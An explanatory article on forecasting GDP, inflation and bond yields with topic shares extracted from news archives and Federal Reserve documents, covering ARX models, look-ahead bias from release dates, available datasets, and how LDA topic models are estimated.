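# Forecasting economic and market series with topics extracted from financial text

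## What it means to forecast with topics from text

In applied economics, forecasting with topics from text means measuring what newspapers or central-bank documents are about and using those measurements to help predict series such as output growth, inflation, interest rates or share prices. The measurements come from a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. The groups have no names until a person labels them. In *The Structure of Economic News*, Bybee, Kelly and colleagues (2020) fitted such a model to about 800,000 articles from *The Wall Street Journal* and gave the label "oil market" to a group that includes "opec", "oil minister" and "oil demand". Averaging over a day's articles gives each topic's share of that day's paper, for example 2% for the oil market and 1% for takeovers.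 Forecasters then add these topic shares, which some economists call news attention, to an otherwise ordinary forecasting equation.

### Why use text at all

Official statistics are published late and then revised. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes three estimates of each quarter's gross domestic product (GDP), roughly one, two and three months after the quarter ends. The growth estimate changes by an average of half a percentage point between the first and second releases, and by 0.2 points between the second and third (BEA, 2016). The BEA also updates its figures every September, generally going back at least five calendar years, according to its *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023).

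Anyone making a decision in September 2026 had to do so without an official estimate of third-quarter growth. The quarter ended on 30 September, and four weeks later BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at an annual rate of 3.4%. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised that to 4.3% on 25 November.

Sometimes a statistical agency never publishes a scheduled figure. During the US government shutdown of autumn 2025, BEA cancelled its first estimate of third-quarter growth and scheduled an initial figure for 23 December (BEA, 2025). The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collected no consumer price data from 1 October to 12 November, according to its *2025 Federal Government Shutdown Impact on Consumer Expenditure Surveys*, and used September's prices in place of the missing October survey data. It also cancelled October's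 consumer price report and moved November's to 18 December, after the Federal Reserve's last meeting of the year, according to Bloomberg's *BLS Axes October CPI Report, Sets Dec. 18 for November Data* (2025).

*News media vs. FRED-MD for macroeconomic forecasting* (Ellingsen, Larsen and Thorsrud, 2020) gives three reasons for using news. The first is that news is timely. The second is that it covers the whole economy, whereas most other high-frequency data come from financial markets, whose record in predicting output is unstable. The third is that news may be close to what households actually know when they form expectations and decide what to spend. Search-engine and social-media data are just as timely, but they do not go back far enough to test a forecast over several recessions.

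News text adds less to official statistics than it seems to, because journalists spend much of their time reporting those statistics. Text helps when reporters pick up layoffs, cancelled orders or nervous lenders before they show up in official data, but much less when an article repeats last week's data release.

Interest rates and share prices are available immediately and are not revised, so text has no publication delay to fill. In theory, prices also already reflect whatever traders have read. A forecaster who uses text here is assuming that prices absorb some written information slowly or incompletely, for instance what a central bank's minutes imply about its next decision. This makes it harder to forecast market prices with text than to estimate an official statistic before its release.

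### The equation and the four steps

In its simplest form the task fits on one line:

y(t+h) = a + b·y(t) + c₁·x₁(t) + c₂·x₂(t) + … + error

Here y is the target, the series to forecast, t is the present period, and h is how many periods ahead we forecast. The term b·y(t) represents the target's past, for which most applications allow several values. Each x is a topic share known at time t, and each c is that topic's weight, estimated from the data.

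Suppose that growth this quarter is 2%, that a is 1.0 and b is 0.3, and that a single "recession" topic has a weight of −0.4 for each percentage point of the newspaper it fills. If the topic fills 1% of the paper, the forecast for next quarter is 1.0 + 0.3 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.2%. If it fills 3%, the forecast drops to 0.4%. The numbers are invented, but linear forecasts of this kind are calculated the same way.

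Without the x terms the equation is an autoregression, or AR model. With them it becomes an ARX model, the X standing for "exogenous". Larsen and Thorsrud (2015), in *The Value of News*, set up their test in exactly these terms. For each target they estimated one AR equation and then a separate ARX equation for every topic, and asked whether the topic improved on the target's own past. (Their weights can also drift over time, since more coverage of a subject may be good news in one decade and bad news in another.)

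To forecast with topics from text, researchers collect the text, extract topics from it, convert the topics into time series, and use those series to make a forecast. Ellingsen and his co-authors collected 22.5 million Dow Jones news articles from January 1985 to April 2020 and extracted 80 topics. They averaged the articles' topic mixtures by day and then by month, and used the averages to forecast quarterly growth in US GDP, consumption and business investment. The choices made at each step can change the forecast, and a careless choice at any step can let in information from after the forecast date.

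### What "exogenous" means here

An exogenous predictor is an input that the model uses to forecast the target but does not itself forecast. The topic shares are exogenous because they appear only on the right-hand side of the equation, and no second equation explains them. To forecast GDP growth two quarters ahead, Ellingsen and colleagues estimate a separate equation linking today's topics directly to growth two quarters later, so they never need to forecast the topics.

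In much of economics, "exogenous" describes something that moves independently of the system under study, like the weather in a model of wheat prices. Here the word does not imply anything about cause. News depends on the economy, since journalists write about recessions when they happen. News may also affect the economy. Larsen and Thorsrud concede that a gloomy newspaper could make readers spend less and so cause the slump it described, and that their method cannot rule this out.

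Some evidence on direction comes from Granger causality, which tests prediction despite its name. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past values improve predictions of the other beyond what is already in the equation. In the Dow Jones data, Ellingsen and colleagues found that the average news topic Granger-causes almost 40% of the numerical economic indicators, while an indicator at best Granger-causes under 20% of the topics. So news more often leads the statistics than follows them. Many topics still respond to the economy, though, and the comparison excludes pairs in which each series predicts the other, which are the clearest cases of feedback. News may also lead only because it reports economic changes before the statistics do, without causing them.

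A topic's weight in the equation reflects how coverage and growth have been related, not the effect of coverage on growth. If an editor doubled the paper's recession coverage without any change in the economy, the invented model above would cut its growth forecast, and the forecast would be wrong. The weights hold only as long as journalists respond to events roughly as they did during the years used for estimation.

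Some economists do not treat news as exogenous. Bybee and colleagues include attention to recession news in a vector autoregression (VAR), a system in which every variable, including news, depends on the past values of all the variables. A VAR therefore forecasts the news along with the economy. It also has many more coefficients, so in practice it can include only one or a few topics.

### How to tell a good forecast from a bad one

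Adding a predictor to an equation almost never worsens its fit to the data used to estimate it, even when the predictor is noise. With 80 topics and about a hundred quarters of data, an equation can fit the past closely and still be useless for forecasting. Larsen and Thorsrud tested 80 topics against six targets, in 480 regressions. Although their method discards weak predictors, a topic they labelled "Literature" still appeared useful for predicting Norwegian investment. They suspected, probably rightly, that the relationship was spurious.

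The usual safeguard is an out-of-sample test, which scores forecasts only on periods later than the data used to fit the model. Ellingsen and colleagues first fit their equations to data from 1985 to 1995 and forecast the quarters that followed. They then added each new stretch of data, re-estimated the equations and forecast again, up to early 2020.

A forecast's score means little without a benchmark. The simplest benchmark is the no-change forecast, which sets next period's value equal to this period's and is surprisingly hard to beat for asset prices. An autoregression is the next simplest. Surveys of professionals, such as the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters, are harder to beat because the respondents also read the news. A topic model must therefore extract information from the news that they failed to use.

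The most common score is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared forecast error. For example, if growth is 2% and then comes in at 3%, 1% and 2% over the next three quarters, the no-change forecasts are 2%, 3% and 1%. Their errors are 1, −2 and 1 percentage points, so the squared errors average 2 and the RMSE is 1.41. A topic model that forecast 3%, 2% and 1% would have errors of 0, −1 and 1, for an RMSE of 0.82. Dividing 0.82 by 1.41 gives a relative RMSE of 0.58, and any value below one means the model beat the no-change benchmark. Because squaring makes an error of two points count four times as much as an error of one, a single quarter with very large errors can determine which model scores better over twenty years.

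The RMSE measures only the error of the central forecast. Many forecasters also publish a range, which the log score takes into account. It is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, and higher is better. Suppose two people both forecast 2% growth with normally distributed uncertainty, one with a standard deviation of 1 point and the other with 0.25. If growth is 2%, the more confident forecaster scores better, 0.47 against −0.92. If growth is 3%, that forecaster is penalized for overconfidence, scoring −7.53 against −1.42, even though both have the same RMSE.

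A forecast of the current period is called a nowcast. On the day in November 2026 when BEA revised its third-quarter GDP figure, Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, reported the new figure alongside GDPNow, the Atlanta Fed's running estimate from numerical data. GDPNow put fourth-quarter growth at 2.9%, two months before BEA's own first estimate for that quarter was due. Text is most likely to help with nowcasts, particularly early in a quarter. In the study by Ellingsen and colleagues, a nowcast made at the end of a quarter's first month has to reach two quarters beyond the last GDP figure in their data.

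Revisions also make forecasts harder to score. A forecast of 3.4% for the third quarter of 2026 matched the figure published in October but missed the revised November figure by 0.9 points.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Researchers make three claims that sound alike: topics move with the economy, they predict it, and they improve predictions made from other data. Each claim needs its own test, and evidence for one may not support another.

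The easiest claim to show is that topics move with the economy. Bybee and colleagues found that two topics, "takeovers" and "control stakes", help explain 58% of the variation in the volume of leveraged buyouts, which are company purchases financed largely with debt. A close fit is easier to find with 180 topics to choose from, but the match in subject suggests that the model is measuring what its labels describe. This is not a forecast, because the articles and the deals happen at the same time. Bybee and colleagues also say that such links are not causal.

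A topic must precede the growth it predicts. Even then, it can predict growth simply because weak quarters tend to follow weak quarters, so news about the last slump would help predict the next weak number. Larsen and Thorsrud controlled for this by including the target's past values in the equation. That control doesn't show whether the topic adds information beyond what was already available from share prices, unemployment claims or business surveys.

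A forecaster who already has economic and market data needs to know whether topics add anything to it. Bybee and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation rise in recession coverage went with a 1.7% fall in industrial production after twelve months, even after controlling for stock returns, interest rates and measures of uncertainty. This is evidence that topics add information, but they estimated the relationship from the whole historical record rather than by forecasting forward from past dates. Ellingsen and colleagues ran a stricter test. They compared out-of-sample forecasts from topics with forecasts from FRED-MD, a public set of more than 100 monthly US indicators, using the data available at the time of each forecast.

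Claims can change between versions of the same paper. In the abstract of the 2021 working paper *Business News and Business Cycles*, Bybee, Kelly and colleagues report that news attention "explains 25%" of aggregate stock market returns, meaning that the two move together. In the abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024, they report that attention can forecast those returns. The 25% is not a forecasting result, since predicting returns that well would bring profits that nobody has made.

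### Where the method came from

The standard topic model is Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), which treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities over words. Blei, Ng and Jordan presented it at a conference in 2001 and published the full account in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2003), which tested it on modelling documents, classifying text and predicting people's preferences, but not on economic forecasting.

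LDA reached economics about a decade later, again for a purpose other than forecasting. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, first drafted in April 2014, used topic shares to measure how discussion changed in the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, after a change in transparency. In 1993 its members learned that transcripts of their meetings existed and that the public would read them. Afterwards, less experienced members covered more topics when discussing the state of the economy and fewer when debating policy. The three economists wrote that they knew of no earlier use of LDA in economics. The transcripts would have been little use for predicting the committee's next move, since the Fed releases them only after five years.

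Larsen and Thorsrud turned to prediction in 2015 to test the theory that news about the future drives booms and slumps. Earlier researchers had no direct measure of news and used share prices as a stand-in. Larsen and Thorsrud took 459,745 articles published in the business daily *Dagens Næringsliv* between May 1988 and December 2014 and kept the topics that helped predict something, reasoning that real news should have predictive power. They said they were not trying to compare forecasting models, and they calculated their 2015 scores on the whole sample at once. *The value of news for economic developments* (Larsen and Thorsrud, 2019), the published article, reports separate out-of-sample experiments.

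The idea has since gone into regular use in Norway, where Retriever's *Financial News Index (FNI)* uses daily topic series to track GDP growth. The index rests on the same hypothesis as the 2015 paper, that the more space a newspaper gives a topic, the more likely that topic is to matter for the economy. Norway was a convenient place to start because small countries tend to have only a few business newspapers, so Larsen and Thorsrud could use the largest.

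## Choosing the text and recording when it became public

A forecaster of the US economy has more text to choose from than Larsen and Thorsrud had in Norway. Most researchers use either news archives or Federal Reserve documents. News arrives daily in large quantities, but publishers own it and charge for access. The Fed's documents are free, but it publishes only about forty a year, not counting speeches, and much of the wording carries over from one to the next.

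Every text has a subject date, when the events or meeting it describes took place, and a release date, when the public could first read it. Archives often file documents by subject date, but a fair test of a forecast must use the release date.

### News archives

Dow Jones owns both its newswires and *The Wall Street Journal*, and licenses the archives. Ellingsen and colleagues used 22.5 million Dow Jones articles from a 35-year period that includes several recessions. That is about 1,700 articles a day, enough to measure topics daily. *The New York Times* is a general newspaper, so less of it is relevant to the economy. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes text collections to researchers, licenses about 1.8 million *Times* articles, but they stop in June 2007, six months before a severe recession began.

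Licences usually let researchers publish topic shares but not the articles behind them. Other economists can re-run the forecasting equation, but they can't check the text cleaning or the topic model without buying the same archive. Anyone who wants to keep forecasting also needs a licence that covers future articles in the same form as the old ones.

A newswire stamps each story to the minute, while a printed newspaper carries only the date of the morning it appeared. The exact time hardly matters for quarterly GDP, but it matters a great deal for daily share prices, because a story published after the market closes at 4:00 p.m. can only help to predict the next trading day. Time zones also cause mistakes. A copy of Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026), a Dow Jones story, gives the time as 6:15 p.m., which is Universal Time. It was 2:15 p.m. in New York,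 fifteen minutes after the Fed released the statement. A researcher who took 6:15 as New York time would assign the story to the wrong trading day.

### What the Federal Reserve publishes, and when

The FOMC has eight scheduled meetings a year, and most of the Fed's regular documents follow that timetable.

**Statements.** *Warsh's gamble* (Rugaber, 2026) traces the post-meeting statement to 4 February 1994, when the Committee announced its first rate increase in five years. Since 2000 the Committee has issued one after every scheduled meeting, about 215 by October 2026. The statement comes out at 2:00 p.m. on the last day of the meeting, so its subject date and release date are the same. Statements are very short, and in June 2026 the new chair, Kevin Warsh, cut the length from 341 words in April to 132. In the *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (Federal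 Reserve, 2026), Warsh announces that one meeting in 2027 will deal only with strategy, with no vote on interest rates and no statement planned. He expects two such meetings in 2028.

**Minutes** run to several thousand words and summarize the staff's briefings and the members' arguments, without attributing most views to anyone by name. About 270 sets have been published since 1993, when they took their present form. The Fed releases them three weeks after the decision, according to the Federal Reserve's *Meeting calendars, statements, and minutes (2021-2027)*. The gap is nearly always 21 days but shrinks around holidays, and the minutes of the November 2024 meeting came out after 19. Until the end of 2004, the Committee held each set of minutes until after its next meeting, so a program that adds three weeks to every meeting date will date the minutes of the 1990s too early.

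Transcripts are near-verbatim records of whole Fed meetings, released to the public about five years later. In *Structural Estimation with Unstructured Data*, Casella, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues (2026) used the transcripts from 1987 to 2019, the latest available at the time. They separated the discussion of the economy from the debate over policy because they did not know in advance which would be more informative. Transcripts are the richest Fed text, but the series has a break in 1993, when the change in transparency that Hansen, McMahon and Prat studied altered how members spoke.

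The Beige Book collects what businesses and other local contacts tell the twelve regional Reserve Banks. The Cleveland Fed's *Fourth District Beige Book* (2026), for instance, covers Ohio and parts of Pennsylvania, Kentucky and West Virginia. Each Bank writes a chapter, and the Banks take turns writing the national summary. According to the San Francisco Fed's *What Is the Beige Book?*, a new issue appears eight times a year, two weeks before each FOMC meeting.

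The series begins in 1970, but for its first thirteen years only policymakers could read it. Rolnick and Runkle (1999) give the history in *The Federal Reserve's Beige Book*. Arthur Burns, then the Fed's new chair, wanted the district reports in writing before each meeting, which led to the confidential Red Book. In 1983 Walter Fauntroy, the District of Columbia's delegate to Congress, asked the Fed to publish the Green Book, which contains its staff's forecasts. The Board refused and offered the Red Book instead, with a new cover. It timed the release for two weeks before each meeting so that readers would consider the contents out of date.

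An outsider could not have used this text to make a forecast in 1975. Whether a model that forecasts from 1990 onwards may learn from the 1975 issues depends on when the Fed released the old issues, and Rolnick and Runkle's article establishes only that the Minneapolis Fed had them online by 1999. The cautious choice is to start in 1983. Du, Haberkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Anecdotes Matter?*, start their regressions in 1980, so the first three years use text that the public had not yet seen. Their out-of-sample tests begin in 2020, so those forecasts did not depend on text that was still private, but a simulation of an investor's decisions in 1981 with the same series would use text that the investor could not have read.

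Rolnick and Runkle's colleagues had read and scored 265 issues by the late 1990s. At eight issues a year, the total is now close to 490.

The Federal Reserve's seven governors and twelve Reserve Bank presidents give speeches often and on no fixed schedule. The text normally goes online the same day, so the speeches are easy to date. It is harder to choose which ones to include, because many are about bank supervision or local history and have nothing to do with interest rates. George Pearkes, a strategist at Bespoke Investment Group, told Rugaber that officials' remarks would get more attention now that Warsh has removed hints about future rates from the Fed's statement.

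**Press conferences.** Ben Bernanke held the Fed's first post-meeting press conference in April 2011, then held one after every other meeting. Jerome Powell later moved to one after every meeting, which doubled the number of documents without any change in the economy. The file that the Fed posts on the day can be incomplete. For the 28 October 2026 conference, it posted four pages, marked preliminary, that had Warsh's opening statement but not the questions and answers. Those were public that afternoon because anyone could watch them live, but a forecaster who relies on the official transcript has to use the date when the full file appeared.

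### Ready-made datasets

Several groups have already collected and labelled Fed text, which saves weeks of work. The Fed lets anyone copy most of the text on the Board's website, but the researchers license their labels separately, so a company that wants to sell forecasts has to check each licence.

The best known collection is *Trillion Dollar Words*, which Shah, Paturi and Chava released in 2023. According to beSpacific's *Federal Reserve communications*, it covers the minutes and speeches since 1996 and every press conference since the first in April 2011, up to mid-October 2022. It includes the raw text, the details of each document and a smaller set of key sentences. Human readers labelled a sample of those sentences hawkish (pointing to higher interest rates), dovish (pointing to lower ones) or neutral. The labelled sentences carry a Creative Commons licence that rules out commercial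 use. The collection probably lacks the speeches of the twelve Reserve Bank presidents, because its documents come from the Fed's own website and those speeches appear on the Banks' separate sites. It also ends years before the shorter statements of 2026.

Kanganis and Keith (2025), in *OP-FED*, raise two objections to the dataset built by Shah and his co-authors. Shah and his co-authors selected sentences by keywords such as "inflation", so they missed sentences that argue for a rate cut in other words. They also labeled as dovish any sentence that implies easier policy ahead, even a plain remark that inflation is muted. The second objection seems less serious for forecasters, since low inflation often comes before lower rates, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know what a particular official thinks.

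Kanganis and Keith built their own dataset, Op-Fed, which contains 1,044 sentences with surrounding context from 286 transcripts of meetings between 1977 and 2008. Annotators marked whether each sentence expressed an opinion and, if so, whether it concerned monetary policy. For opinions about monetary policy, they judged whether the sentence supported or opposed the claim that the Fed should tighten policy. They also recorded how much of the preceding conversation they needed to decide. In a trial sample, 65% of the judgements about policy direction needed more than the sentence itself, because a member who agrees with a proposal rarely repeats it.

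Op-Fed has gaps because of how Kanganis and Keith built it. Fewer than 8% of transcript sentences take a side on policy, so they used a model to look for sentences likely to contain opinions. This roughly doubled the number of useful examples, but it also made the proportions in Op-Fed differ from those in the transcripts. They also removed every speaking turn of more than 500 words, since these were almost always staff briefings on the economy. That makes sense for studying opinions, but a forecaster of output might want the briefings most. The transcripts stop in December 2008, just as the Fed cut its interest rate to nearly zero and turned to large bond purchases.

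A free set of Beige Book text on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, starts in 1970. Its date column gives only the year, and the rows within a year are out of order. In 1973, for example, the May report comes after the August one. A forecaster who treated every 1973 entry as available in January would be reading some of them almost a year early. The set is usable after someone matches each entry to the dated issues in the Minneapolis Fed's archive. Entries range from 20 to about 31,500 tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of those from the early 1970s have between 400 and 1,300, about the length of a national summary, so the longest entries must contain something else. The publication schedule has also changed, from twelve entries in the set for 1971 to eight issues a year now.

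Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025), in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*, use a Beige Book corpus in which every sentence has a topic label. They keep only the sentences labelled as summary or overall economic activity, and match each issue to the FOMC meeting two weeks later. These labels are subject headings and need no interpretation, unlike the word groups that a topic model finds. However, a fixed list of headings does not include subjects nobody expected, such as the supply-chain trouble that followed the pandemic.

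### What a forecaster could read on 13 November 2026

Suppose that on Friday 13 November 2026 someone wants to forecast the two-year Treasury yield on 9 December, when the FOMC will announce its next decision. The Federal Reserve released the September minutes on 7 October (*Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, September 15-16, 2026*, 2026) and the latest Beige Book on 14 October (*Federal Reserve Releases Beige Book*, 2026). The Committee last met on 27–28 October, but the minutes of that meeting came out on 18 November, too late for this forecast (*Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, October 27-28, 2026*, 2026).

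| Document | Release date | Readable on 13 November? |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of the September meeting | 7 October | Yes |
| October Beige Book | 14 October | Yes |
| Statement from the October meeting | 28 October, 2:00 p.m. | Yes |
| Warsh's opening statement | 28 October | Yes |
| Minutes of the October meeting | 18 November | No |
| November Beige Book | 25 November | No |
| Transcript of the October meeting | Late 2031 at the earliest | No |

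Suppose a program files the minutes of the Fed's October meeting under 28 October, the date in their title. A forecast made on 13 November then uses a document that the Fed did not publish until 18 November. Averaging topics by month makes the error larger, because the minutes count toward October's topic shares and so enter a forecast dated 31 October, eighteen days before their release.

When the target is yields, the mistake makes the model look better than it is. Traders read the minutes on 18 November, and if they learn something, yields move that afternoon. A model that already has the minutes on 13 November seems to have predicted the move, and in a backtest (a simulation of forecasts on past dates) it gets the same false advantage eight times a year. For quarterly GDP the distortion is probably smaller, since the economy usually changes little in three weeks.

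Using the Beige Book can introduce two less obvious timing errors. Du and colleagues take the last issue in each quarter as that quarter's value. For the fourth quarter of 2026, that is the 25 November issue, which is available for a forecast made at the end of December but not for one made on 13 November. A monthly series built from the Beige Book also has gaps. For example, the Federal Reserve's list for 1999 has no issue in February, April, July or October. Interpolating between the issues on either side of a gap uses the later one before its release. Carrying the last published issue forward avoids this.

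Recording the actual release date and time of every document is safer than calculating them from a schedule, because schedules change. In February 2026 the Fed's calendar put the last meeting of 2027 on 7–8 December. By November the Committee had moved it to 16–17 November, as EconoTimes' *Fed Sets Seven Rate Votes for 2027, Reserves October for Strategy* (2026) reported. The numerical data in the same equation need similar care, since agencies revise them.

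### Cleaning the text

Basic text cleaning is much the same across studies. Du and colleagues, for example, convert the Beige Book to lower case, delete numbers and very common words such as "the" and "and", and treat "increase" and "increasing" as one word. Deleting numbers removes the interest rate from an FOMC statement, which does no harm if the forecasting equation already includes the rate.

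Duplicates are the first problem, because they inflate the weight of whatever subject they cover. A newswire may send a headline, a short story, a longer one and a correction, all about one event. Fed texts also overlap. On 28 October 2026 Warsh opened the press conference with several sentences taken almost word for word from the statement, on strong growth, resilient spending and job gains in line with the workforce. Dow Jones also distributed the full statement as a news story, so a researcher who pools Fed documents with a Dow Jones archive would count those sentences three times. Researchers usually compare documents for long runs of shared words and keep the earliest copy, with its time stamp. This discards some information, since the number of outlets that repeat a story is a rough sign of how important editors think it is.

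Boilerplate is text that recurs regardless of the news. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, September 15–16, 2026* (2026) open with the place and time of the meeting and a footnote on abbreviations. Later pages have the date at the top, and a program that converts the file to text can insert it into the middle of the discussion. The news item about October's Beige Book gives the Federal Reserve Board's street address and telephone number but doesn't mention the condition of the economy. If boilerplate isn't removed, its words can form a separate topic or become part of a real one.

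A change in a document's format can look like a change in the economy. A ten-word clause on energy prices takes up 2.9% of a 341-word statement but 7.6% of a 132-word one, so the energy topic's share would more than double in June 2026 even if the Committee's concern stayed the same. The Beige Book has changed in smaller ways. In 1983 the staff began to remove the names of businesses. In March 2021 the Minneapolis Fed added two sections to its chapter, including one on workers' experiences, according to its *Beige Book Archive*. This presumably increased coverage of labour in that district, regardless of what was happening to jobs. A forecaster can limit the problem by measuring topics within sections that exist throughout the sample, or by letting the topic's average level shift on the date of the change.

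Changes in what a newspaper covers are harder to spot, because no one announces them. Rolnick and Runkle searched *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* for mentions of the Beige Book. They found almost none before the 1987 stock market crash, then six articles in 1988, 18 in 1993 and 45 in 1998. The Fed published the same kind of report throughout, but reporters and traders had started paying attention to it. A topic built around the Beige Book would have risen more than sevenfold in ten years, and estimating a forecasting equation could easily have linked that rise to the long expansion of the 1990s.

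Changes to the archive can cause the same problem. If a newswire has 1,000 articles a day, 100 of them about layoffs, and the publisher adds 250 sports stories a day to the archive, the layoffs topic falls from 10% to 8% although the number of articles on layoffs has not changed. Fixing the list of outlets and sections at the start, and calculating shares only within it, prevents this. It would not have caught the change when the papers began covering the Beige Book, which happened within the business pages. The best check for that kind of change is to compare sources, because a jump in only one newspaper probably reflects an editor's decision, while a jump in several at once may reflect news. Even this check can fail, since all three papers began covering the Beige Book in the same years.

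## Estimating topics from the text

LDA converts the clean, dated documents into topic shares, which are numbers that a forecaster can put into an equation. It estimates the shares from a table of word counts and a number of topics that the researcher chooses.

### Word counts, topics and mixtures

The table of word counts has a row for each document and a column for each term in the vocabulary. For *The Wall Street Journal*, Bybee and colleagues had 763,887 articles and 18,432 terms, which makes about 14 billion cells, nearly all of them zero. The counts ignore word order, so "unemployment rose as inflation fell" and "inflation rose as unemployment fell" give identical rows. Topic shares therefore measure the subject of a text much better than the direction of events. Researchers recover a little of the word order by counting common phrases, such as "oil demand", as single terms.

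A topic's word probabilities add up to one across the whole vocabulary. Suppose that "layoffs" has a probability of 2% in a labour topic and 0.1% in a banking topic. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the worked examples below.) In an article that is 40% labour and 60% banking, the chance that any given word is "layoffs" is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 0.1% = 0.86%. In general,

P(word w in document d) = θ(d,1)·φ(1,w) + θ(d,2)·φ(2,w) + … + θ(d,K)·φ(K,w)

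where θ(d,j) is topic j's share of document d, φ(j,w) is the probability of word w in topic j, and K is the number of topics.

The same word can have a high probability in several topics. Steyvers and Griffiths, in *Probabilistic Topic Models*, use the example of "bank", which appears with "money" and "loan" in one topic and with "river" and "stream" in another. The other words in the document determine which sense is meant.

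Statisticians describe LDA with a "generative story", an account of how documents could arise. Each topic gets a randomly drawn set of word probabilities, and each document gets a randomly drawn set of topic shares. Each word in a document is then produced by drawing a topic according to the document's shares and a word according to that topic's probabilities. Real documents are not written this way, but the story is useful because a computer can work backward from the words to the topics and shares that were likely to have produced them.

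The first two draws come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of shares that add up to one. Each draw has a setting, called a prior, which acts like imaginary words added before any real ones. The document prior, α, adds α imaginary words from every topic to each document, and the word prior, β, adds β imaginary occurrences of every vocabulary word to each topic. Documents tend to concentrate on a few topics when α is below one and to spread across many when α is large.

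### Estimation, one word at a time

A topic model has to estimate the hidden topic behind each word in a text. *Forecasting with VAR-teXt and DFM-teXt Models* (Ferreira, 2021) uses 169 FOMC statements, which contain 29,903 words after cleaning. With 20 topics, the number of ways to assign those words to topics has almost 39,000 digits, so no computer can try them all. *Finding scientific topics* (Griffiths and Steyvers, 2004), which extracted topics from the abstracts of a scientific journal, popularised a way around this called collapsed Gibbs sampling. Much of the economic work now uses this method.

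The sampler starts by giving every token (each single occurrence of a word) a random topic. It then visits the tokens one at a time, removes the current one from the counts and draws a new topic for it. The chance of drawing topic j is proportional to this weight:

weight of topic j = [n(w,j) + β] / [n(j) + V·β] × [n(d,j) + α]

Here n(w,j) is the number of times word w currently belongs to topic j across all documents, n(j) is the number of tokens in topic j, V is the size of the vocabulary, and n(d,j) is the number of other tokens in the same document that belong to topic j. The fraction measures how typical the word is of the topic, and the last bracket measures how much of the document already belongs to the topic. The method is called "collapsed" because φ and θ drop out of the calculation, leaving only counts.

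Suppose a model has two topics, labour and banking, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, and the sampler reaches the word "layoffs" in a ten-word document. Elsewhere in the archive, "layoffs" accounts for 40 of the 1,900 tokens assigned to labour and 2 of the 1,900 assigned to banking. Of the other nine tokens in the document, three are assigned to labour and six to banking.

- Labour: (40 + 0.1) / (1,900 + 1,000 × 0.1) × (3 + 0.5) = 0.02005 × 3.5 = 0.0702
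- Banking: (2 + 0.1) / (1,900 + 1,000 × 0.1) × (6 + 0.5) = 0.00105 × 6.5 = 0.0068

The word "layoffs" is assigned to labour with probability 0.0702 / (0.0702 + 0.0068) = 91%. The document alone favours banking, by 65% to 35%, but the word's earlier assignments favour labour more strongly. Because the topic is drawn with these probabilities, "layoffs" will still be assigned to banking about one time in eleven.

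Each draw changes the counts used for the next. If "layoffs" is assigned to the labour topic, the labour count rises to 41, which makes the next "layoffs" slightly more likely to be assigned there too. Words that often appear in the same documents gradually collect in the same topics, although the procedure uses no information about their meanings. The result also depends on the random first assignment, because an accidental cluster in it can grow into a topic.

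A sweep is one full pass over the archive, and Bybee and colleagues ran 300. Researchers usually discard the early sweeps, when the assignments still reflect the random start, and then calculate each topic's share of a document. If the ten-word document ends with four labour tokens, labour's share is 40%, or (4 + 0.5) / (10 + 2 × 0.5) = 41% with the prior included. Bybee and colleagues leave the prior out here, so a topic that receives none of an article's words gets a share of exactly zero.

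Gibbs sampling is one of several ways to fit the model. Blei and colleagues used variational inference, which replaces the random draws with an approximation that a computer can optimise directly. Bybee and colleagues cite a 2009 comparison that found little difference in fit between the methods once their priors were well tuned.

### Scoring new documents

A forecaster needs topic shares for each day's news as well as for the archive. Refitting the whole model every day would be slow and would change the topics. "Querying" avoids both problems by holding the word probabilities fixed and sampling only the new document's topic assignments. The weight becomes φ(j,w) × [n(d,j) + α]. If "layoffs" appears in a new document with nine other words, one assigned to labour and eight to banking, the weights are 0.02005 × 1.5 for labour and 0.00105 × 8.5 for banking. Sampling then assigns the word to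 labour 77% of the time.

Querying also lets researchers estimate topics from one unit of text and measure them in another. Ferreira split the 169 statements into 693 paragraphs to estimate the topics, then scored each statement as a whole.

If the topics are estimated only once, new words have no probabilities. Ferreira gives the example of a British model whose training text ends before the word "Brexit" became common. The model would not count the word, however often it appeared later. Re-estimating the topics over time adds such words, but may change what the topics mean.

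### How many topics

Researchers must set the number of topics, K, before fitting LDA. They have chosen it based on statistical fit, how closely related the words in each topic are, whether people can interpret the topics, and how well the topics forecast.

Bybee and colleagues chose K, the number of topics, mainly by fit. They tried every tenth value from 50 to 250 and compared the models using Bayes factors, which measure how probable the archive is under each model and penalise topics that add little. As a check, they split the articles into ten parts, estimated the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, rotating through all ten. Fit was best at 170 to 180 topics by both methods, and they used 180. Other studies report perplexity, which also measures how well a model predicts words. A perplexity of 1,000 means that the model is as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among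 1,000 equally likely ones.

Coherence measures whether a topic's most probable words tend to appear in the same documents. In one common version, the score for a pair of words is the logarithm of the share of documents containing one word that also contain the other. If "opec" appears in 100 articles and "oil" appears in 80 of those, the pair's score is log(0.8) = −0.22. If "wedding" appears in only one of the 100, the score for "opec" and "wedding" is log(0.01) = −4.6. A topic's coherence is the average score over pairs of its top words, and researchers choose the number of topics, K, that gives the highest average coherence across topics.

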